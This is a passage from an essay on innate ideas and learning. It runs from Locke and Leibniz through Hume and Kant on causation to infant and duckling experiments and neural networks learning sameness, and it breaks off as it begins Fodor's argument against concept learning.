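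Infinity is a good test of this account, because nobody has ever seen anything infinite. Locke's explanation is roughly that we get the idea of a particular length, such as a foot, from sight and touch. We then find that we can repeat this idea and join the copies to make two feet, then three. After each addition we are just as able to make another, and we have no reason to stop. For Locke, the idea of infinite space is the idea of this growth without end.

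Locke denies that we have any positive idea of a completed infinite space. Descartes believed that we have a positive idea of an infinite being, and that we could not have constructed it from thoughts about our own finite minds. So Locke explains a weaker idea than Descartes's. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds the same pattern throughout empiricism, where empiricists explain some of what nativists think we understand and dismiss the rest as an illusion. Here Locke probably dismisses too much, since mathematicians now reason precisely about completed infinite collections. But they reason from a few written axioms, and needn't have been born with the idea.

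Locke treats the wax in much the same way. He admits that neither sensation nor reflection gives us an idea of substance, the underlying thing that has the wax's colour, shape and smell. He thinks we have no clear idea of it, only a vague supposition that something is there. He uses this against the nativists, arguing that if any ideas were innate, we might expect them to be the ones we can't get for ourselves.

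### Leibniz's marble

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered Locke almost point by point in *New Essays on Human Understanding* (modernised by Jonathan Bennett in 2005), a dialogue in which one speaker presents Locke's views and the other Leibniz's. According to Bennett's *Leibniz's New Essays*, Leibniz finished the book at about the time Locke died, but it was not published until about half a century after Leibniz's own death. For a long time Locke's side seemed to have won. In 1905 the Open Court company published a condensed edition of Locke's *Essay* that left out nearly all of Book I, on the ground that the controversy over innate ideas "is a dead issue".

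Leibniz gives up the argument from universal agreement almost at once. He observes that smoking tobacco spread to nearly every nation in less than a century, so a belief could spread the same way. He regards wide agreement as a sign that a principle is innate, but not as proof. Locke's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who relied on agreement, but not against Leibniz.

Leibniz rejects the assumption that we must be aware of whatever is in our minds. We know countless things that we aren't thinking about, and sometimes we can't recall them when we need them. He also argues that we have perceptions too faint to notice. When we hear the roar of the sea, we must be hearing each wave a little, since a hundred thousand nothings would not add up to a sound. Locke could answer that whatever is in our memory was once conscious. But Leibniz asks why nature couldn't have stored something there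 that we never acquired, and Locke has no good reason to think this impossible.

This defeats the argument from children's ignorance as Locke states it. A child who can't state a principle, or even understand it, may still have it in some form. But the nativist still needs evidence that the child has it. We know a forgotten name is in someone's memory because they used it last week, but there is no such evidence for a principle the child has never used.

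Leibniz answers that children and uneducated adults do use the principles, without thinking of them. Anyone, he says, is upset when a liar contradicts himself about something they care about. He compares the principles to the unstated premise of an argument, and also says we need them for thinking as we need muscles and tendons for walking. An unstated premise is a piece of information, whereas muscles enable us to do something without containing any statement about how to do it. The second comparison works better for the rules of logic, because if we had to store every rule as a statement, we would need a further rule to tell us how to apply it, and so on for ever.

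So some of what we start with is probably procedure, and Locke's attack on innate propositions doesn't apply to it. He also has little reason to object to innate procedures, since he already grants that we are born able to compare ideas and reason about them. Rules of logic apply to every subject, so by the domain test described earlier, even a thorough empiricist can accept that they are innate.

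### Veins and capacities

Leibniz answers the dilemma about capacities by comparing the mind to a block of marble. If the marble is uniform, a sculptor can carve Hercules or anything else from it, and we wouldn't say that Hercules was in the block. But if the marble has veins that mark out the shape of Hercules, then Hercules is in a way innate in it, even though the sculptor still has to work hard to uncover and polish the veins. Leibniz says that ideas and truths are in us in the same way, as dispositions and tendencies.

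This shows that Locke left out a possibility between conscious knowledge and a bare capacity to learn, namely a disposition to learn some things more easily than others. We would now call such a disposition an inductive bias, and every learner that generalises must have one. Locke's charge that nativism is empty therefore fails as a general objection.

It has more force against what Leibniz says next. He accepts that all of arithmetic and geometry is innate, including theorems that nobody has yet thought of, because the mind can find them within itself. He even holds that something we learn can be innate. A theorem that takes a mathematician a year to prove would then be innate, although it clearly isn't by the modern definition, "acquired independently of learning". It is hard to see what the veins are in such a case, apart from a general ability to reason carefully. Locke can fairly ask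 what the veins would make easier to learn, and what they would make harder. Leibniz says that innate truths have a special affinity with the mind, but the only sign of it he gives is that we come to accept them.

Locke and Leibniz also disagree about where the ideas in the principles come from. Leibniz agrees with Locke that a proposition can't be innate unless its ideas are. He therefore accepts that "sweet is not bitter" isn't innate, because it applies a principle of logic to ideas from the senses, but he maintains that "a square is not a circle" is. He thinks that ideas such as being, unity, substance and sameness are innate because we find them in ourselves. We are, in his phrase, "innate to ourselves", so we have the idea of substance because we are substances and the idea of change because we change. He adds that Locke has more or less conceded this by allowing reflection as a source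 of ideas.

But being a single thing doesn't give anyone the idea of unity, since a stone is a single thing and has no ideas. We also have to notice that we are single things, and that seems to be what Locke calls reflection, which he counts as experience. Leibniz may be right that these ideas don't come through the eyes and ears, but Locke never said that all ideas did. On this point they disagree largely about whether "experience" includes experience of oneself.

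### Why instances can't establish necessity

Leibniz's most important argument is about truths that could not have been otherwise. The senses show us only particular cases, and however many we see, they can't show that something must be so. The Greeks and Romans always saw day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but near the North Pole it doesn't, and even in Greece it would stop happening if the sun ceased to exist. In geometry, by contrast, once we have proved a theorem about squares, we don't need to keep checking squares. Leibniz concludes that the proof must rest on principles within the mind, although we would never think of them if the senses didn't prompt us. He believes that animals expect only what happened last time in a similar case, and that this is why people can trap them so easily.

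Leibniz is right that we can't establish a necessary truth by counting instances, but it doesn't follow that the ideas used to prove it are innate. A child learns the word "uncle" from experience, by meeting a few and hearing what people call them. Once the child understands what an uncle is, it can work out that every uncle is male without checking more uncles. Locke similarly says that people accept self-evident truths on first hearing because, once they consider the ideas involved, they can't judge otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia accordingly attributes to him a rationalism without nativism.

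Leibniz could reply that the child has to use logic to reach its conclusion about uncles, and didn't learn logic from uncles. That seems correct, but again it supports only the claim that a general ability to reason is innate. To show that the idea of the square is innate, he would need to show that we couldn't have formed it from the squares we see, and his argument about necessity doesn't show this.

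### Being innate doesn't make a belief true

A principle that we are born disposed to believe might still be false. One early critic, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia mentions without naming, asked how we know that experience isn't meant to burn away our innate beliefs, as a farmer burns off wild growth before planting. A defender might reply that God gave us these beliefs and would not deceive us, but that argument is circular unless we have an independent reason to believe it.

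Descartes was aware of the difficulty. In the third *Meditation* he says that nature has taught him to believe that his ideas resemble the things outside him. He does not rely on this belief, because it comes only from an impulse, and his natural impulses have misled him before. Instead he trusts the "natural light", by which he sees clearly that something must be true, for instance that he exists if he is doubting. Innate ideas allow him to think about extension or God, but his conclusions are justified because he perceives them clearly. He thus separates the origin of a belief from its justification. He must therefore be able to tell a clear perception from a strong conviction, which is notoriously difficult.

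Leibniz drew a similar line between instinct and the natural light. We follow the rules of inference by instinct, and logicians then show why those rules are valid. He wanted proofs even of axioms that seemed natural, except the most basic ones, such as "A is A". He also agreed with Locke that people often call their prejudices innate to avoid defending them.

Both men took geometry as a model of certain knowledge, and its later history shows why the separation matters. In the nineteenth century mathematicians developed consistent geometries in which the angles of a triangle don't add up to 180 degrees. Einstein's theory of gravity, which observations support very well, uses such a geometry to describe actual space. If people are born expecting space to follow Euclid's rules, their expectation is accurate enough for building houses but slightly wrong near a star. Euclid's theorems still follow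 from his axioms, but we had to use measurements to find out whether those axioms describe the space we live in.

Learning a belief doesn't make it true, either. Thousands of observations supported the Greeks' rule about day and night, but it was still wrong at the pole. Immanuel Kant later made justification the central question, asking what entitles us to apply a concept such as cause, however we came to have it.

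## Cause: Hume, Kant and learning from data

Kant took up this question because of the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who he said had interrupted his "dogmatic slumber". Locke and Leibniz had disagreed about whether we are born with ideas such as cause. Hume asked what the idea of a cause contains, and argued that nobody has ever observed one event making another happen.

### Hume's billiard balls

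Hume's *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a chapter of his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), starts from a principle close to Locke's. The principle is that every simple idea copies an impression, which is something we have sensed or felt. To find out what we mean by a cause's power to produce its effect, we should therefore look for the impression that this idea copies.

Hume looks first at physical objects. One billiard ball hits another, and the second one moves. We see the first motion and then the second, but nothing that ties them together. Hume argues that if we could see a power in the first ball, we could predict the result of the first collision we ever saw.

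Hume argues that we don't feel this power even in ourselves, when we decide to raise an arm and it goes up. We learn only from experience that we can move our fingers at will but not our liver. A man whose leg has just become paralysed may try to move it, feeling as much in command of it as ever. The will also acts on muscles and nerves that most people know nothing about, so we can hardly be aware of how it moves them.

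Repetition is the only source left to consider. After watching many collisions, we expect the second ball to move as soon as the first one hits it. The later collisions look the same as the first, so they can't contain an impression that the first one lacked. Only the observer has changed, because his mind now passes by habit from one event to the other. Hume concludes that this felt transition is the impression he was looking for, and that when we call two events connected, we mean only that they have become connected in our thought.

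Hume defines a cause as an object followed by another, where every object like the first is followed by one like the second. He then restates this "in other words": if the first had not existed, the second never would have. But the two definitions aren't equivalent. Storms regularly follow a sharp drop in the barometer, yet a storm would have come even if nobody had owned a barometer. One event can therefore regularly follow another without depending on it, and a learner that records only regularities may miss the difference.

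### What Hume leaves built in

In Hume's account, the learner has no innate idea of cause but starts with some tendencies to connect ideas. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, he lists three relations that lead the mind from one thought to another: resemblance, contiguity (nearness in time or place), and cause or effect. A portrait makes us think of the person, one room of a building makes us think of the next, and a wound makes us think of pain.

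Including cause in this list looks circular, since the idea of cause was supposed to come from association. Presumably only a disposition to form habits from repeated pairings is built in, and such a habit makes us think of pain when we see a wound. In *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume calls this disposition an instinct implanted by nature. He compares it to our ability to use our limbs without knowing about the muscles that move them. He says reason is too slow and unreliable to replace it, and infants don't have reason yet.

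So Hume builds in a learning rule and a standard of resemblance, which the rule needs because no two collisions are exactly alike. Both apply to every subject, which makes him an empiricist by the domain test. He also thought the argument about innateness was largely irrelevant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of innateness, his position was that nobody could be born with an abstract idea of causal power, because there is no such idea.

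Habit doesn't explain everything, however. A child who burns a hand on a stove once will usually avoid the stove from then on. Hume could answer that the child has already learned from many other experiences that what happened once tends to happen again in the same circumstances. That is plausible, but it means the child has learned something about causes in general as well as about particular pairs of events.

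### Kant's reply

Kant agreed with Hume that we don't perceive necessity and can't work out by logic alone what a given cause will do. But he thought habit explains only why we feel compelled to expect an effect, not why we judge that the effect had to follow.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008) explains Kant's answer with his own example of the sun warming a stone. At first I notice only a pattern in my perceptions, that the stone feels warm whenever the sun has shone on it long enough. If I judge that the sun warms the stone, I claim that the warmth follows from the sunlight, for everybody and without exception. My perceptions don't contain this claim. According to Kant, the mind adds it by applying the concept of cause, and this step is necessary for what he calls experience, meaning knowledge of objects rather than a series of sensations.

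In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Kant argues that we couldn't do without the concept of cause. Our perceptions always come one after another, whether or not anything is changing. I can look at a house from the roof down or from the ground up, but when I watch a ship drift downstream, I have to see it upstream first. To recognize that the ship is changing position while the house stays as it is, he argues, I must think of the order of my perceptions of the ship as fixed by a rule, and so I must already be using the concept of cause.

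This may show that I need some idea of an order that doesn't depend on me. It is less clear that I need to think anything caused the ship to drift. My perceptions come in a fixed order because the ship was upstream first, and they would come in that order even if it had moved for no reason.

Kant thought that the mind supplies the general principle that every change has a cause, but that we have to learn particular causal laws from experience, for example that sunlight warms stones. He still regarded these particular laws as necessary, and admitted that this was puzzling, since experience shows only what happens, not what must happen. Most twentieth-century English-speaking commentators concluded that he agreed with Hume about particular laws. The encyclopedia article disagrees, because Kant repeatedly says that an effect follows its cause always and necessarily.

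Kant denied that the concept of cause is innate. In a later essay, he wrote that his *Critique* allows "absolutely no implanted or innate representations". He held that only the "ground" of such concepts is innate, by which he seems to have meant the mind's capacities. In *Leibniz on Innate Ideas and Kant on the Origin of the Categories*, Vanzo reconstructs how we might acquire the concept of substance. We make many judgments that ascribe a property to a thing, notice their common form, and get from it the idea of something that has properties. The concept of cause would come in the same way from judgments of the form "if this, then that". Sensations prompt these judgments but contribute nothing to the concept's content.

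The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the mind, as Kant describes it, to a digital camera, which imposes a grid of pixels on every photograph although it contains no picture of a grid when it leaves the factory. Vanzo argues that Kant's concepts are still innate in Leibniz's sense, because we are born with a disposition to form them. This seems right, and it puts Kant closer to the nativists than his denial that the concepts are innate suggests. But the comparison also explains why he cared little whether they were called innate. If the sensor were damaged after the camera left the factory, the flaw would appear in every photograph just as the grid does. Kant's argument strictly requires only that the mind impose causal order, whether or not it has done so from birth.

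### Launching

In the 1940s the Belgian psychologist Albert Michotte challenged Hume's claim about the billiard balls. He showed adults displays in which one shape moves up to another and stops, and the second moves off at once. They said they saw the first shape launch the second. They did not report this when there was a delay before the second shape moved. Michotte concluded that we sometimes have a causal impression that is "clear, genuine, and unmistakable", and that we can abstract the idea of cause from it just as we abstract the idea of shape from seeing shapes. He also believed that the mechanism behind this impression is innate and is the source of all our causal ideas (Saxe and Carey, 2006, *The perception of causality in infancy*).

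Hume could reply that adults have seen thousands of collisions, so the impression might itself come from habit. Psychologists therefore turned to infants. Baillargeon, in *Infants' understanding of the physical world*, describes the best-known experiment, which Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble published in 1987. Six-month-olds repeatedly watched one of two films until they lost interest. In one, a red brick hit a green brick, which moved off immediately. In the other, the green brick moved half a second after it was hit. The researchers then played each film backwards.

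Playing either film backwards reverses the direction and order of the movements. In the film without a delay, it also reverses the causal roles, because the green brick now launches the red one. Infants looked longer at the reversal of this film, although the two reversals should interest them equally if they see only movements. Bélanger and Desrochers (2001), in *Can 6-month-old infants process causality in different types of causal events?*, also found that infants of this age recognise launching as causal.

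Researchers disagree about how much this shows. Kominsky, Li and Carey (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, credit six-month-olds with a "rich understanding" of causation by contact. The philosopher Stephen Butterfill is more sceptical in his lecture notes, *Detecting Launching*, because the infants only discriminate between films and the adults only give verbal reports, which are a poor guide to what people perceive. Infants might, for instance, see the film that has no delay as a single movement, and so notice more easily when it changes direction.

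Six-month-olds have also had time to see many things bump into each other, so Regolin and Simion (2013), in *The cradle of causal reasoning*, tested newborns. The babies preferred a launching display to one with a delay and one with the same two movements in the opposite order. The preference also depended on whether the path from one object to the other was continuous. This is good evidence that babies respond to the pattern before they can have formed a habit from watching collisions. But a baby could prefer the pattern without taking it to involve a cause, and the experiment didn't test whether newborns notice a change of roles.

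Other findings count against Michotte's claim that all causal ideas come from launching. Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) showed three-month-olds a person who reached for an object and changed it by touching it. The infants looked longer when the person reached inefficiently, but this difference disappeared if a short gap in space and time separated the action from its effect. So infants are sensitive to people as causes at an age when they can barely reach for things. In *Infants' inferences about insides reveal parallel causal representations*, Carey proposes that infants start with several separate ways of representing causes and join them up later.

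Even if the launching impression is innate, Hume is right that it doesn't reveal a necessary connection. The bricks in the film were only images, and neither pushed the other. The visual system produces the impression whenever the timing and contact are right, so having it can't be the same as detecting a real cause.

Infants also learn a great deal about particular causes. In Baillargeon's experiments, infants of two and a half months expected a toy bug to move when a rolling cylinder hit it, and to stay still otherwise. At about eight months, they began to expect a box to stay put when hit if it was taller than it was wide. Baillargeon suggests that they learn this when they start pulling themselves up by table legs and the bars of their cots, which don't move, unlike the cups and rattles they have handled before. If so, they learn it largely by acting on things.

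### One table, several causes

Acting on things is useful because observation alone can fail to show which of two things causes the other. Suppose someone checks a porch at many random times and records whether the light is on (A) and whether the dog is barking (B). The light is on half the time, so P(A) = 0.5. The dog barks 80% of the time when the light is on, P(B given A) = 0.8, and 20% of the time when it is off, P(B given not-A) = 0.2. Multiplying these probabilities gives the share of each combination.

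| | Dog barking | Dog quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Light off | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |

Perhaps the light disturbs the dog, or perhaps the barking wakes the owner, who turns on the light. The dog barks half the time (0.4 + 0.1). The light is on 80% of the time when the dog barks (0.4 / 0.5) and 20% of the time when it doesn't. An owner who turned on the light at these rates would produce the same table.

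A fox could also produce these probabilities. Suppose a fox is there half the time, a motion sensor has the light on 90% of the time when the fox is there and 10% of the time when it isn't, and the dog barks 87.5% of the time when the fox is there and 12.5% of the time when it isn't. The light and the barking then occur together with probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.4, and the other three entries also match.

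No amount of further checking would help, because all three explanations predict the same table. Their predictions would differ if somebody intervened, for instance by tossing a coin to decide when to turn on the light.

| Explanation | Chance of barking if someone turns the light on | Chance of the light being on if someone makes the dog bark |
|---|---|---|
| The light makes the dog bark | 0.8 | 0.5 |
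| The barking brings on the light | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A fox sets off both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recording which came first would help a little. If the light always came on before the barking, the barking couldn't have caused it, but the fox could still have caused both.

Causal-discovery methods work out causes from data, and can sometimes do so without interventions if there are more variables. Suppose that smoke and steam can each set off an alarm, and that they occur independently overall. When the alarm is ringing and there is no steam, smoke becomes much more likely. If smoke instead set off the alarm and the alarm somehow produced steam, smoke and steam would tend to occur together overall. So if they are independent overall but related when the alarm is ringing, this indicates that both are causes of the alarm.

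This inference needs assumptions, usually that no hidden factor influences two of the variables, that variables with no causal link between them are independent, and that no two influences cancel out exactly. Even then, many cases stay undecided. For example, a chain from X through Y to Z produces the same pattern of dependence as a chain from Z through Y to X, or as Y causing both X and Z. Some methods add assumptions about the form of the influence, such as that the effect equals some function of the cause plus independent noise. That would not help in the porch example, where the numbers are the same in both directions.

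The same limit applies to a neural network. One trained only to predict what the observer will record on the porch can learn the table perfectly and still have no way to tell whether turning on the light would make the dog bark. But a language model's training text is full of reports of things people did and what happened next. If the model reads that the owner turned on the light by hand several nights running and the dog slept through it, it has evidence against the first explanation without having intervened itself. So its correct answers to causal questions don't show that observation without intervention was enough. To use such reports, though, the model has to treat a light that somebody turned on differently from one that just happened to be on.

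### Learning what a cause is

Causal-discovery methods start with a theory of what causes are like. In *Learning a Theory of Causality* (2010), Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum asked whether a learner could also acquire part of that theory from data. They focused mainly on the idea of an intervention, which they defined as a variable that nothing else in the system influences and that influences at most one other variable.

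The researchers gave their learner a small logical language with terms such as "for all", "not" and "at most one", and a relation R(x, y), meaning that y depends on x. The language also included a label, A, which meant nothing at first, and two observable features that a variable might have. They used it to write eleven possible laws. Some were correct, such as "nothing influences an A-variable", and others were wrong for causes, such as "every variable is directly linked to every other". Combining up to five laws at a time gave 691 consistent theories, which the learner initially treated as equally likely.

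The data came from 50 separate systems of four variables each. In every system one variable was an intervention, and the first feature marked it perfectly, while the second feature was a distraction. A feature like the first might correspond to an infant's feeling that "I did that". The learner compared theories by Bayes's rule:

P(theory given data) ∝ P(data given theory) × P(theory)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Since all the theories started out equally probable, the one that made the data most probable ended up the most probable.

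In most runs the correct theory ranked highest with fewer than 30 observations per system. After about 60, the learner worked out the individual systems as well as one that had the correct theory from the start. Surprisingly, it usually learned the general theory before it had worked out most of the particular systems. Goodman and colleagues call this the blessing of abstraction.

A simplified case shows why this can happen. Suppose a law rules out half of the possible causal diagrams for each system, but never the right one. A theory with this law divides its probability among half as many diagrams, so the right one gets twice the probability. Once the data have identified the diagram in one system, the odds in favour of the law have doubled. After ten such systems they have grown by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. When the data are weaker, each system contributes a smaller factor, but evidence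 for a general law accumulates across all the systems, while evidence for each diagram comes only from its own system's data. So the learner did best when its observations came from many systems. With 500 systems it needed only about three observations of each to catch up, but with five it learned very slowly.

*Learning to Learn Causal Models* (Kemp, Goodman and Tenenbaum, 2010) similarly describes a learner that extracts what several causal systems have in common and then learns new ones faster. General knowledge of this kind would let the child who touched the stove once draw a conclusion from that single burn, and it needn't be innate.

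The results weaken a common argument for nativism, that abstract knowledge must be innate if infants have it before they know many particular facts. But they come from an ideal learner that compared every theory exactly, using data from a world that obeyed one of those theories, so they show what is possible in principle and not what babies do. Goodman and colleagues do cite evidence that children take a while to reach the adult notion of cause. Two-year-olds are still better at recognising a possible intervention when a person carries it out, when the objects touch, or when an adult describes the event in causal language.

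The learner also needed help from its starting state. It learned extremely slowly when neither feature marked the interventions, but when the features picked out only half of them, it learned almost as fast as with a perfect marker. Goodman and colleagues therefore recommend a "minimal nativism", which combines powerful general learning with a few crude detectors for particular kinds of event. They suggest that a sense of one's own agency or Michotte's launching mechanism could be such a detector. The newborns' preference for launching isn't a concept of cause, but if Goodman and colleagues are right, it could draw a child's attention to the events from which the child can learn one.

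Goodman and colleagues also built in more about cause than their list of laws suggests, because they assumed that dependence has a direction and never runs in a circle. The learner could discover which variables were interventions and what made them special, but it did not have to discover that influence runs one way. A nativist can still claim that this part of the concept must be innate, and the experiment gives no evidence either way.

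## Sameness: ducklings, infants and neural networks

Two red balls can be the same as each other, and so can two musical notes, but the two pairs have no colour, shape or sound in common. A learner therefore can't detect sameness by looking for a particular feature, and has to compare the two things in each pair. Plato's equal sticks raised a similar problem. Researchers can test sameness in almost the same way on an animal, a baby and a machine. They let the learner experience some examples, then present new ones made of things it has never met. A learner that has only memorised the first examples should do no better than chance on the new ones.

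### What ducklings follow

Soon after hatching, a duckling learns to recognise and follow a moving object, normally its mother, in a process called imprinting. Martinho and Kacelnik (2016), in *Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of "same or different"*, asked whether a duckling could imprint on a relation. According to Wright and Kelly (2017), in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*, each duckling spent 25 minutes with two objects that hung at eye level and moved around a circular arena. Some ducklings saw identical objects, and others saw objects that differed in shape or colour. After half an hour in the dark, the duckling had ten minutes to follow either of two new pairs, one of identical objects and one of different objects. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Bird-brained?*, a duckling that had imprinted on two spheres might have to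 choose between a pair of pyramids and a cube paired with a cuboid.

According to Life Lines' *Study suggests ducklings understand same vs different* (2016), 32 of 47 ducklings in the shape test and 45 of 66 in the colour test followed the pair with the familiar relation, or 77 of 113 (68%) overall.

Monkeys and pigeons learn the relation far more slowly than ducklings. When Wright and Kelly's group rewarded them for correct answers about pairs drawn from eight pictures, they needed 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn these pairs and were still at chance on new pictures. They did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones only after the training set had grown to 128 pictures for monkeys and 256 for pigeons. This comparison somewhat overstates the ducklings' advantage, because they only had to prefer the kind of pair they had already seen, while the other animals had to give a different answer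 for each relation. Clark's nutcrackers, relatives of crows, scored 66% on new pictures after training on the first eight. Wright and Kelly infer that skill with relations is built into the brains of such birds. That may be right, but these nutcrackers came from the wild and had presumably compared many things before.

The duckling result, if it holds, supports an unusually clean poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A duckling that imprinted on two spheres saw no mismatched pair in training, so the training can't have taught it how matching pairs differ from mismatched ones. It must already have been able to tell whether two things match. An empiricist can still accept this ability as innate, because it is domain-general.

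Other researchers disputed the result within months. Jean-Michel Hupé argued in *Comment on "Ducklings imprint on the relational concept of 'same or different'"* (2017) that a more robust analysis of the same data called the conclusion into question, because it showed that chance could have produced the result much more easily. Jan Langbein and Birger Puppe objected that many individual ducklings had moved at random. Random movement doesn't explain the total, because if every duckling had chosen by coin flip, 77 or more out of 113 would have chosen the matching pair in only about one in ten thousand experiments. But this calculation doesn't address Hupé's criticism, because it ignores how strongly each duckling preferred its pair. Martinho told Gizmodo that he and Kacelnik remained confident and would repeat the experiment.

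Two years later, the same laboratory published a related experiment, *Ducklings imprint on chromatic heterogeneity* (Martinho-Truswell, McGregor and Kacelnik, 2019). Twelve ducklings saw a series of cubes with multicoloured faces, and another 12 saw a series of cubes in a single colour. In the first test with new cubes, 10 of the 12 ducklings in the multicoloured group preferred the multicoloured one, though this preference had faded by the fifth test. The single-colour group behaved no differently from 12 ducklings that had seen no cubes.

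Martinho-Truswell and colleagues accept that this suggests a simpler explanation of the original result. A pair of different objects is more varied and less symmetrical than a pair of identical ones. A duckling might respond to the amount of variety in front of it without representing a relation between two objects. This would be a more modest ability than the concept of sameness, but the duckling would still have to compare one part of what it sees with another, without training.

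### Infants and syllables

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues published the best-known experiment on sameness in infants. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences that followed one pattern, such as ABB ("ga ti ti") or ABA ("ga ti ga"). They then heard sequences of new syllables, such as "wo fe fe" and "wo fe wo". Each sequence played for as long as the infant looked towards a flashing light. In the first experiment, 15 of 16 infants listened longer to the sequences that broke the familiar pattern, by 40% on average.

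An infant might have passed this test just by noticing that "wo fe fe" contains an immediate repetition and "wo fe wo" does not. Marcus and colleagues therefore compared AAB with ABB, which both contain such a repetition, and all 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. The researchers concluded that infants learn rules with variables, as in algebra, so that "A, then B, then B again" applies to any syllables.

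The experiment became a textbook finding, but larger studies have failed to reproduce it. Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, played the original recordings to 96 infants at four Dutch laboratories. On average, the infants listened to the familiar pattern for 6.52 seconds and the new one for 6.60 seconds. The recordings used English sounds, so the Dutch infants might have attended to the strange syllables and missed the pattern.

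That explanation works less well for *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), which used new recordings made from sounds common to many languages. Thirty laboratories tested 839 infants aged five to twelve months, and the main analysis included 650 of them. The data were about 30 times more probable if the pattern had no effect on listening than if it had one. Only one of the 31 samples showed an effect. The researchers also found no effect among the infants who matched the original ones in age, language and method, though there were only 19 of them.

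An earlier pooled analysis of 91 results had found a small average effect, but Geambașu and colleagues note signs that unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. The 1999 experiment is therefore weak evidence for innate rules. The new results don't show that infants can't learn such patterns, because an infant could notice a change without finding it more interesting than what came before. But a robust ability should have appeared somewhere in a sample this large.

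Studies of the newborn brain do not rely on where infants look. In 2008, Judit Gervain and colleagues used near-infrared light to measure blood flow near the surface of the brain while newborns listened to syllables. Sequences with a repetition produced a stronger response in speech areas on the left side, according to the summary in *Hemispheric Asymmetries in Repetition Enhancement and Suppression Effects in the Newborn Brain* (Bouchon, Nazzi and Gervain, 2015). *The newborn brain is sensitive to the communicative function of language* gives "mu-be-be" and "mu-be-ga" as examples of sequences the newborn brain distinguishes.

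The syllables varied widely, so the newborns can't have been responding to one particular sound. They probably detect when one syllable repeats another. But this requires only comparing neighbouring sounds, which is much simpler than using a rule with variables. Newborns have also heard muffled speech in the womb, so even this ability may come partly from experience.

### From failure to success in neural networks

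Marcus designed his experiment partly to challenge neural networks. He argued that the simple networks of the time couldn't pass it because they had no variables. Suppose each syllable has its own input unit, which outputs 1 when the syllable plays and 0 otherwise. Training changes each weight in proportion to the input it carries. If "wo" never plays during training, its unit always outputs 0, so the weights leading from it stay at their random starting values. The network then has no basis for treating "wo fe fe" like "ga ti ti".

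This argument depends on giving each syllable a separate unit. If the units stand for features that syllables share, such as particular vowels, some of what the network learns about old syllables carries over to new ones. Several researchers soon published networks that reproduced the infants' results, but researchers still disagree about what this meant. It is also now less clear which results a network should reproduce.

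Networks had more difficulty with pictures. Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reported in 2018 that convolutional networks, which slide the same small feature detectors across the whole image, struggled to tell whether two shapes in an image were the same. The networks failed when there were too many different shapes to memorise. The task became easy when the researchers gave a network each shape separately. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to have been in picking out which parts of the image to compare.

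In 2023, Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues got a much better result with networks already trained on large collections of images. After further training on same-different pictures, some of these networks were almost perfect on a kind of picture not included in that further training. The best were transformers, networks that compare each part of their input with every other part. This shows that a network can learn to apply "same" to unfamiliar things, but these networks had a comparison step in their architecture and a great deal of earlier visual experience.

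*Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) reports that convolutional networks can also acquire the relation through meta-learning. Several networks start from the same initial weights, and each trains on a different task. An outer procedure then adjusts those initial weights so that all the networks learn better. The adjusted weights are part of each network's starting state, although no person set them by hand. The experiment shows that an ordinary architecture can represent sameness and that a suitable starting state can come from data. It doesn't show that the network would learn the relation from random initial weights.

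As of 2026, there is little doubt that neural networks can learn sameness. Engineers can still greatly reduce the training required by building the comparison into the network.

### What a built-in comparison saves

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) contains a version of the task simple enough to work through by hand. Each object is a list of *d* random numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to about 1. The network trains on pairs drawn from a fixed set of objects, and half of the pairs match. The test uses new objects.

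A designer can build in a comparison by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products:

a · b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

If the two objects are identical, this is the sum of the squares, which is about 1. If they are different, positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the sum is close to 0. With *d* = 100, the typical deviation is about 0.14 for identical pairs and 0.1 for different ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separates nearly all of them. The network only has to learn where to put the threshold, and it could learn this roughly from one pair of each kind. The same threshold works for objects the network has never seen.

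A network that only memorised its answers would need vastly more. A hundred objects form 100 × 100 = 10,000 ordered pairs, of which only 100 match, and adding one more object would add 201 pairs to memorise. Real networks usually generalise better than this, but one without the comparison step has to learn some equivalent of the multiplication from examples. The title of the 2025 paper suggests that how well it does this depends on how "rich" its learning is, or roughly how much training changes the network's internal features.

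Taylor Webb and colleagues use the name "relational bottleneck" for architectures that pass on only the results of comparisons. The later layers receive the number 0.97, for instance, but not the two lists that produced it. They therefore can't memorise the objects, so whatever they learn has to apply to any objects with the same relation.

This restriction also has drawbacks. The later layers don't receive the colour of a matching pair, so the designer has to provide another route for tasks that depend on colour. Something also has to separate the objects before the comparison, which is the step that made Kim, Ricci and Serre's task easy. And the comparison doesn't determine in which respect two things should match. A relational bottleneck supplies the general relation "same", but for a large triangle and a small one to count as the same shape, the network first has to turn them into similar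 lists, which it usually learns to do from data.

### Fodor's argument that nobody learns a basic concept

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no learner, whether a person or a machine, could acquire a basic concept by learning. Rule and Piantadosi (2025), in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*, distinguish three versions of his argument. The version from 1975 is about how people learn what a made-up word means. Suppose someone sees various shapes and works out that a "dax" is anything small or red. To test this hypothesis, they must already have the concepts small, red and or. They have learned something about daxes, but they could already think of things as small or red. In outline, the argument is:

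1. Learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about what it applies to and testing this against evidence.
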